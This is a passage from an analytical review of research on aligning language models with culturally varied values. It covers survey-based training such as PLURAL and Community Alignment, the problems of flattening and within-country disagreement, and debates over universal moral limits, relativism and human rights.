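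Training reduced the average error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). The 27.7% is relative to the original Llama, before this training, although the abstract says it is relative to "strong baselines". Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced the error by at most 6.3%.

Using real survey answers seems to improve the training. For India, the team used the same procedure to generate 5,000 triplets from invented Indian characters. Training on these reduced the error by 7.0%, compared with 18.1% for 5,000 PLURAL triplets. The gains were smaller for other models, with two versions of Qwen 2.5 improving by only 6–7% for Brazil.

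The team also asked people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of their country's values. Participants chose the PLURAL model's answer over the original model's 66% of the time. The preference was clear in India (72%) and Japan (71%), but the result in Brazil (58%) could be due to chance. These figures probably exaggerate how often users would notice a difference, because the team used the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most. GLOBE is also an imperfect standard, since middle managers don't represent a whole country.

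### Community Alignment and the missing answers

Annotators can only choose between the answers they see. If someone tells a chatbot about a bereavement and every answer is secular, annotators who would prefer religious comfort can't express that preference. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study by Meta, examined how common this problem is.

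Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person read 20 ordinary chatbot requests and chose between four answers to each. For most requests, the researchers had prepared a balanced answer and others that emphasised tradition, secular reasoning, security or self-expression. People's preferences varied widely within every country, but the English answers of 21 language models were almost all secular and favoured self-expression, and covered only 41% of people's preferences.

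Generating several answers separately doesn't solve the problem, since on average a set of four included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time. The figure rose to 60% when one model was asked to write four answers together "that represent diverse values". In a training experiment, models fine-tuned on the more varied sets beat their original versions about 70–90% of the time at expressing a chosen set of values, while models fine-tuned on the usual sets did barely better than chance.

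Zhang and colleagues then used the new method to collect the Community Alignment dataset, in which 3,603 annotators made 233,319 comparisons. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement directly. The training results come from prompts in an older dataset, PRISM, rather than from Community Alignment, and an AI judge chose the preferred answers. The same judge evaluated the trained models, so the experiment shows that varied answers make values easier to learn, but it doesn't show that people liked the resulting models more.

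When Agarwal and colleagues trained Llama on Community Alignment, its error against GLOBE fell moderately for India but not for Brazil. Human evaluators still preferred the PLURAL model only 57% of the time overall, a margin that could be due to chance. PLURAL's clearest advantage is therefore that it covers more countries.

### CultureSPA and Re3Culture

*Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) describes CultureSPA, a method from Tianjin University that trains a model on its own answers instead of new human ones. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B example questions, 260 in all, from the World Values Survey, and the model generated about 13,000 more. It answered each question first with no country named, then as a person from each of 18 countries. The researchers kept the answers that changed when they named a country and trained the model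 on them.

Training with CultureSPA raised the average match with the survey slightly, from 66.22 to 67.29 out of 100. Asking the untrained model to consider how the country relates to other cultures did slightly better (67.50), and combining training with the best prompts gave 69.11. The score fell slightly for some countries, including Germany, China and Ethiopia. CultureSPA can make a model express what it has already learned about Ethiopia, but it can't correct the model's errors about what Ethiopians think. Xu and colleagues compared the model only with each country's most common answer, so a model could get a perfect score while ignoring every minority view.

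Re3Culture, published in October 2026, is a dataset for deciding what models should learn. Its creators have not yet used it to train a model. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants chose situations they considered realistic, important and culturally distinctive, ranked the values that mattered in each, and wrote an answer.

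Participants' answers to a general values questionnaire predicted which of two values they would put first in a concrete situation only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a problem for PLURAL, which derives advice about particular situations from survey answers, although it uses a different survey and procedure.

The team also examined why people in the PRISM dataset preferred one answer to another in conversations about values or controversial topics. Only 11.4% of their explanations mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. A model trained on such choices may mostly learn to write more useful answers. People with different values can also take the same position. For example, a Singaporean and a Chinese participant both wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation, but the first mainly cared about accuracy and the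 second about social order.

Asking people to rank their values avoids some of this ambiguity. An AI judge rated 95.3% of participants' answers as consistent with their rankings. When the researchers swapped the top two values, it still rated 84.5% as consistent, so the order of the values often makes little difference to the answer.

| Project | Source of the values | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
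| PLURAL | Survey answers from 2,000 people in 20 countries | Models write triplets; DPO for each country tested | Error 15.7–27.7% lower in five countries |
| Community Alignment | Choices by 3,603 people in five countries | Annotators compare deliberately varied answers | Varied answers make values much easier to learn |
| CultureSPA | The model's own answers for 18 countries | Training on answers that change when the prompt names a country | Score rises from 66.22 to 67.29 |
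| Re3Culture | Rankings and answers from over 700 people in four countries | Data collection and analysis, no training | General values barely predict priorities in concrete situations |

### Flattening and caricature

Flattening means making people seem more alike than they are, and caricature means exaggerating what sets a group apart. PLURAL provides clear evidence of flattening between countries. On GLOBE's scale, the five countries differ from each other by an average of 0.49 points, but the five trained models differ by 0.09, or 18% as much. Training the models to imitate the preferred answers, instead of using DPO, preserved up to 30% of the variation.

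The small differences between the models make the improvement harder to interpret. If training moved all five in much the same direction, part of the improvement may have little to do with any particular country. Researchers could check this by comparing the Indian model with Brazil's scores. The Indian model's remaining error, 0.94 points, is also nearly twice the average difference between two of the countries. Some of that error may be because the AI judge and the GLOBE managers used the scale differently.

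Models also understate differences within a country. When Yao and colleagues asked language models to imitate people of different ages, regions and ethnic groups, the simulated people differed less from one another than real people did. The models' answers were closer to those of adults under 45 than to those of older people, and in Singapore the models represented the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians.

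The evidence of caricature is less direct. PLURAL instructed the models that wrote the triplets to take sides and argue strongly, so an emphatic speech against strikes may represent someone who only mildly disapproves of them. *NepPlural* (Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina, 2026) found that models attributed opinions to people who had not expressed any. Native speakers judged that 39% of a sample of 300 Nepali comments took no position on migration, but models that had to choose a label assigned a position to these comments too. Allowing the models to abstain solved most of the problem, but all three still labelled a commenter who asked how much one could save abroad as favouring migration.

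Nyachhyon and colleagues also asked models to write as people with particular combinations of opinions, motives, values and emotions. The models expressed a single trait correctly 59–77% of the time, but a whole combination only 33% of the time. The lower figure could arise even if combining traits adds no difficulty, because if mistakes on the four traits were independent, the models would get all four right 12–35% of the time.

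### Fluent but foreign

A model trained for a local language can still express American values. Agarwal and colleagues call such models "fluent but foreign", a phrase from earlier work on regional models. Similarly, Wedgwood and colleagues found that translating a question rarely brings a model's answer closer to local opinion. But language has some influence. Zhang and colleagues found that models favoured secular and self-expressive answers less in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and that some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

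PLURAL uses only English to keep the effects of language separate from those of values. But a Zimbabwean who writes to a chatbot in Shona needs it to handle both the language and the values, and tests in English can't show whether the model would also express its new values in Shona.

### Disagreement within a country

Training a separate model for each country avoids averaging across countries, but it still averages across people within each country. The 100 Indians in PLURAL disagree with each other, and a single Indian model has to learn from all of them. If 60% prefer advice to obey one's parents and 40% prefer advice to decide for oneself, training rewards the model for favouring the majority, just as it does when one model is trained on two countries.

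Developers can at least keep minority answers in the training data. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026), in *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*, trained a model on 366 Indonesian moral questions, each answered by five people. On 72 of the questions, two answers tied for the most votes. The model was 65.1% accurate when trained on the majority answer and 68.9% accurate when trained on all five votes, probably because the full votes distinguish a narrow majority from a unanimous one. The model still had to give one answer to each question, so its higher accuracy doesn't mean that its answers represented the minority.

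Training on smaller groups doesn't completely solve the problem either. On one measure of values, Yao and colleagues found that demographic groups within a culture differed nearly as much as whole cultures did (0.306 compared with 0.354). A developer could train on data from older women in rural Japan, for example, but would have fewer people to learn from, and those women would still disagree with one another.

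### When users disagree with their community

Yao and colleagues asked participants for their own answers and for the answers they thought their community would expect. The two sets were similar but not the same. Language models' simulations were usually closer to what participants thought their community valued than to what they valued themselves. People can also misjudge their community's values, especially if opinions have changed recently.

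PLURAL's evaluators judged what was typical of their country, not what they would want to hear. One Japanese evaluator described a national emphasis on harmony but added, "I personally place more importance on individual expression and human diversity." A model that closely matched Japan's values could therefore still give this person poor advice.

One of the test dilemmas is whether to apply for a senior job that several colleagues also want. Suppose a woman in Osaka asks a chatbot this question, and it tells her not to apply because harmony matters more. That advice may suit her if she shares that value, but if she doesn't, it would help her more to hear that her colleagues may resent the application and how she might handle that. Schweda and colleagues' objection to predicting patients' wishes from their culture also applies here, because she can say what she wants.

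A user sometimes needs the community's view, for example when she asks what her husband's parents will expect at a funeral. Developers could teach a model to recognise these requests if their data recorded, as Re3Culture does, whether people were speaking for themselves or describing their community.

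## A proposal for universal limits with local adaptation

A model that learns a community's values also learns its prejudices, which can include the belief that a husband may hit his wife. Developers could try to prevent this by setting moral limits that apply everywhere and letting the model adapt to local values only within them. Yaacov (2025) sets out a detailed version of this idea in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*.

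### Yaacov's two levels

Yaacov is a moral pluralist, so he thinks several conflicting answers to a moral question can all be acceptable. According to *Moral pluralism* (Weinstock, 1998), pluralists, unlike relativists, believe there are rational constraints on what can count as a moral value.

In Yaacov's design, these constraints form a universal threshold, which excludes unacceptable arguments and options. Developers would first train a language model on works of philosophical ethics that reject relativism. They would then show it cases where a reasonable principle leads to an indefensible result. For example, the principle of maximising well-being seems to support killing one person to give their organs to five others. The model should learn to recognise similar mistakes in new cases. It should also reject arbitrary criteria and any norm whose only justification is its local or subjective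 origin.

The model would then adapt to a community. Local institutions could add values from religious texts, cultural traditions or professional codes, and say which matter most to them. The model would also learn from people's choices how much weight the community gives each value. Yaacov would let a country put merit above equality, but would not let it discriminate against a religious minority.

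When values conflict, the system would first look for a solution that satisfies everyone. A robot nurse, for instance, could put a quiet fan beside a patient who wants a breeze instead of opening a window that would chill the patient in the next bed. If the system found no such solution, it would try compromise or compensation, and if those failed, it would choose the option with the strongest reasons. This takes time, so the system would also train a faster model for urgent decisions.

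Yaacov calls the proposal a "conceptual blueprint" and has not built or tested any of it. He leaves open which philosophical works to include, whose judgements should guide the local training, and what the system should do when the reasons on each side are almost equally strong. He also accepts that a system might reason well about morality without reliably acting on its conclusions.

### Citizens first for public housing

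Yaacov considers favouring compatriots a legitimate value, but one that can become an excuse for discrimination. Suppose a city wants its system to give citizens priority for public housing and to keep foreigners out of emergency shelters. The table shows how his procedure might apply here.

| Step | Possible decision | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Training on philosophical ethics | Favouring compatriots is a legitimate value | Whoever chooses the texts |
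| Training on indefensible results | It doesn't justify denying anyone basic rights, including shelter | Whoever chooses the cases |
| Adding local values | Citizens may come first for permanent flats, but shelters stay open to everyone | The city proposes and the threshold filters |
| Learning local weights | Citizenship counts for as much as two years on the waiting list | Patterns in residents' choices |
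| Deliberating about one flat, which a citizen and a foreign family with a sick child both need | Look for a second flat or temporary housing, then weigh the two claims | The system |

The people who choose the training cases decide the most controversial question, whether emergency shelter is a basic right, before the system deliberates. Yaacov wants the system's reasoning to be open to inspection, so the city could see why it lost, but he describes no way to appeal.

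The procedure also adapts to communities, so it has no obvious way to accommodate a resident who rejects her community's priorities. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), which presents a system that generates local norms to guide a chatbot's advice, recommends letting users contest a norm or decline advice based on it. Yaacov could add a similar right to his design.

The threshold may also exclude serious moral positions. Yaacov thinks it must exclude refusing to sacrifice one person to save a million. But Germany's Constitutional Court relied on human dignity when it refused to let the state sacrifice airline passengers, and dignity doesn't obviously matter less as the number of people who could be saved grows.

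### Moral theories in six languages

In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) built and tested a method that also combines moral theory with local context. They compiled 37 "grounds" for moral reasoning, such as care ethics, individual rights and weighing harms against benefits. The model picks the grounds that suit a situation, then uses them to reason in the user's language. In a fuller version, MET-D, the model also works through invented dilemmas and is trained on its own reasoning from the attempts that reached the correct answer.

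An answer is correct if it fits the values of a described character. In one case, an ethics commission reprimands a fire chief who thought he was allowed to take home wood from trees his firefighters had cut down. The character cares equally about ethical conduct in public service and forgiving honest mistakes. The model should answer "ambiguous" when asked whether this character would find it acceptable to punish the chief.

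The main test contains 1,852 situations in English, Spanish, Chinese, Korean, Hindi and Malay. A model adapted the original American stories to each culture, for example by replacing Amazon with a Korean technology company, and native speakers corrected the results. The table gives average scores for three small models on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Original | MET prompts only | MET-D |
|---|---|---|---|
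| Qwen3-4B | 58.81 | 58.75 | 62.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.70 | 61.29 | 64.04 |
| Gemma3-4B | 60.95 | 57.11 | 64.75 |

Prompting alone made little difference to the Qwen models and made Gemma worse. MET-D raised scores by 3.71 points on average, though unevenly. Qwen3-8B gained 12.94 points in Malay and lost 2.71 in Korean.

Much of the improvement remains when the moral theories are left out of the prompt. After training, Qwen3-4B scored 61.37 without them, and adding them accounted for only 1.43 points of its 3.99-point gain. The theories may still have helped indirectly, because the model was trained on reasoning that used them.

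Lee and colleagues also argue that the most useful grounds reflect each culture. Contractarianism, which judges an act by whether everyone affected could agree to it under fair conditions, helped in Korean and Chinese, and they connect this with Confucian ideas of mutual obligation. But contractarianism is best known from European philosophers such as Thomas Hobbes, so a large benefit in English would have been just as easy to explain. Training in Chinese improved Korean scores by only 0.8 points, whereas training in Hindi, whose word order is closer to Korean, improved them by 2.1. This suggests that grammar matters more than shared culture, at least when a model applies what it learned in one language to another.

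MET has no universal threshold. If a character believes that wives must obey their husbands, the correct answer is whatever follows from that belief. The results are therefore relevant to Yaacov's local adaptation but not to his universal limits. They also give some reason to doubt that small models can deliberate as he hopes. Training made Qwen3-4B use more of the grounds it had selected (61% in English, up from 52%), but the model sometimes mentioned them without weighing them against each other.

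### The argument for a limit

The case for combining local adaptation with a universal limit has four premises:

1. Moral judgements vary between communities.
2. Some of this variation is legitimate, so a system should adapt to it.
3. Some practices are wrong even where most people accept them.
4. A system that adapts without limit will sometimes support those practices.

It follows that the system needs a limit that local acceptance can't override.

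One of Yaacov's examples supports the second premise less than it seems to. He says people in safe societies may put privacy above security, while people in dangerous ones may accept more intrusion. But Wong (1998) explains in *Moral relativism* that societies may apply the same values differently because their conditions differ, so someone who believes in a single correct set of values could accept both policies. Merit and equality are a better example, since two equally safe and wealthy countries might still rank them differently.

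The third premise is hard to deny for practices such as slavery, but the argument shows only that there should be a limit, not where it should be. A badly chosen limit could do great harm, because a system used worldwide would repeat the mistake everywhere.

### The relativist reply

A relativist would question the third premise. If there is "no single true or most justified morality", as Wong describes the view, a practice can be wrong by one society's standards and acceptable by another's, with no neutral standard to decide between them.

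Yaacov objects that relativism provides no criteria for rejecting oppressive norms in other cultures. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) describes a similar objection as common. The objection is a reason to hope that relativism is false, but it isn't evidence against relativism. Yaacov's system couldn't fairly investigate whether relativism is true, because its developers would train it on works that reject relativism.

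Relativists can accept limits, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* names David Wong among relativism's most prominent defenders, and he has written about constraints that every adequate morality would have to meet. A relativist developer can also stop a chatbot from justifying wife-beating on the grounds that the practice is wrong by the developer's own standards. Only normative relativism, the view that it is wrong to judge or interfere with other societies' moral practices, clearly forbids this. That prohibition looks like a universal moral rule, which is awkward for a relativist to defend.

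The dispute therefore affects how developers can justify a limit more than whether they can set one. A developer who believes in universal moral truths can tell the city that closing its shelters to foreigners is wrong, while a relativist can say only that it is wrong by certain standards, which the city may not share.

*Societal and technological progress* (2025) comes closer to relativism in practice. It treats lasting disagreement as normal and argues that people live together through conventions and institutions instead of converging on the same values. On this account, an AI system fails when it behaves inappropriately for its context. This standard works well for manners and much of professional conduct. But where persecution is customary, a system that only followed local conventions would take part in it. Defenders of the view could appeal to a wider convention, such as international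 law, but they would then need to explain why it should override the local one.

### Whose values set the threshold?

Critics can also object that a "universal" threshold would carry the values of one tradition. Yaacov says that pluralism draws on religious traditions and cultural practices as well as philosophy. Yet his design uses religious texts only during local adaptation, after it has taken the limits from the philosophical literature. He bases his pluralism mainly on philosophers who worked in Britain and the United States, such as Isaiah Berlin and John Rawls.

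If a norm must be justified by more than its local origins, rules that people follow because they believe God commanded them may also be excluded. The Orthodox Jewish objection to switching off a ventilator, which led an Israeli committee to propose using a timer, might not meet this requirement.

Yaacov could reply that where a value comes from doesn't determine who can hold it. For example, a Jordanian woman can object to being beaten without having read Rawls. This reply is a good defence of particular limits, but it doesn't explain why developers should look for them mainly in Western philosophy.

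*Positive Alignment* (2026) warns that building one moral doctrine into AI would reproduce "cultural hegemony at scale". It still proposes basing AI on values compatible with liberty and pluralism, although it acknowledges that some traditions put collective stability or ideological purity first. Its limits therefore favour liberal traditions. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (2026) says that its outer limits are independent of any single political tradition, but its examples include bans on incitement, and political traditions disagree about how far such bans should go. Proposals for universal limits would be more convincing if they acknowledged which traditions their limits favour and defended that choice.

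### Human rights as a source

Human rights have a stronger claim to wide support. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 with no votes against and eight abstentions. Delegates from China, Lebanon and India helped draft it, but much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote.

OpenAI already has a policy resembling Yaacov's two levels. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, calls human safety and human rights "paramount". OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says the company won't allow its models to enable persecution or mass surveillance in any country. Local versions may change the language or tone of an answer, but not the substance or balance of the facts. OpenAI's first pilot is for students in Estonia, a democracy whose laws already protect human rights, so the pilot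 is unlikely to be a hard test of those limits.

A list of rights doesn't settle what to do when rights conflict with each other or with public safety. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right. They translated the scenarios into seven other languages and scored the models' answers from 1 (strongly reject the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorse it).

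Most models accepted restrictions on rights more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5, an old model, had an average acceptance score of 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. The models also accepted limits on economic and social rights, such as education, more readily than limits on civil and political ones. When the researchers told Gemma 3 27B to defend government authority, its score rose from 2.27 to almost 5, while Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 with the same instruction. Writing human rights into a model's principles therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will apply them consistently.

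A high score isn't necessarily a mistake, since a government may have good reason to restrict movement after an earthquake. The researchers compared the models with only four people on 20 scenarios, which is too few to establish where the limit should be. Samway and colleagues suggest also testing models against the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights and the ASEAN Human Rights Declaration. The African Charter includes duties to family and society, so developers who used it might draw some limits differently.

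### Agreement between traditions

Developers could instead adopt only the limits that many traditions accept, each for its own reasons. A Catholic might condemn murder because life belongs to God, while a secular philosopher might condemn it because it violates a person's rights. Neither would have to accept the other's doctrine, which makes the charge that developers are imposing one tradition less serious.

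However, traditions can agree on something wrong. For centuries, most major religious and philosophical traditions tolerated slavery. Basing limits on agreement today would also produce strange priorities. In Pew's survey of 25 countries, people were much closer to agreeing that affairs are wrong than that homosexuality is acceptable, so such limits might rule out adultery before they protected gay people. Human rights protect unpopular minorities better and are therefore more likely to conflict with majority opinion.

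*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that disagreement should make us uncertain about which norms are right and how to decide between them. This leaves a gap in the justification for any limits on AI. Agreement between traditions can fill the gap for some limits, but limits matter most where a community accepts something that others condemn.

### Judging distant and past wrongs in seven societies

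Setting universal limits means assuming that some norms apply to people in other societies. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) examines how far people apply their own norms. The researchers interviewed 237 adults in places including California, a Ukrainian village, the Fijian island of Yasawa and a Tsimane' community in Bolivia. Participants judged seven wrongs, such as a man stealing a stranger's money or beating his wife without provocation. They then judged each act again as if it had happened long ago, as if it had happened in a distant society, and as if a local authority had called it "not bad".

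In all seven societies, people on average judged acts less harshly when the acts were distant in time or place. Approval by an authority had a clear effect in four of the societies. Ukrainian villagers changed their judgements most and Yasawans changed theirs much less, with Californians in between. People still generally considered the distant acts wrong.

Jared Piazza and Paulo Sousa objected that only a minority of participants had softened their judgements. Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues replied in *Moral parochialism misunderstood* (2016) that those who did outnumbered those who became harsher by more than eleven to one for distance in space and nine to one for distance in time. These ratios probably exaggerate the effect. The scale had only two negative ratings, "bad" and "extremely bad", so anyone who began at "extremely bad" could change only by becoming more lenient.

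In a later study, *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022) asked 121 people to rate the acts on a nine-point scale, on which 1 meant "extremely bad" and 5 was neutral. Setting the acts in a distant society raised the average rating from 1.98 to 2.23 in Los Angeles and from 2.01 to 2.61 in Seoul. People in both cities still condemned the acts strongly.

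Someone who judges a distant act less harshly may still think that the norm applies there. They may consider a foreign theft just as wrong but care less about it, or blame the thief less because he grew up with other rules. In *Folk Moral Objectivism*, Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021) studied the question more directly by asking Americans about two people who disagree over whether a harmful act is wrong. In earlier research, Americans had often said that both could be right if one came from a very different culture. Sousa and colleagues suspected that participants imagined the foreigner had misunderstood the act, perhaps as part of a ritual the victim had agreed to. When they addressed such misunderstandings, most participants said that only the person who condemned the act was right.

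None of these studies can settle how far moral norms should apply. If everyone cared less about wife-beating abroad, the women there would still suffer as much. Condemning an act wherever it happens would not prove that a norm is universally valid either, since some people believe that homosexuality is wrong everywhere. Fessler and colleagues think people evolved to care most about local wrongs because condemning them brought more benefits, such as a better reputation. Even if this is correct, it explains why people are less troubled by distant wrongs but does not justify it.

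The findings matter more for training, because Yaacov's system would learn from a community's choices how to weigh values and could also learn to take harm to foreigners less seriously. Fessler and colleagues warn that the same tendency can make people indifferent to atrocities elsewhere. The universal threshold would have to correct for this tendency, but the people who set the threshold may share it.
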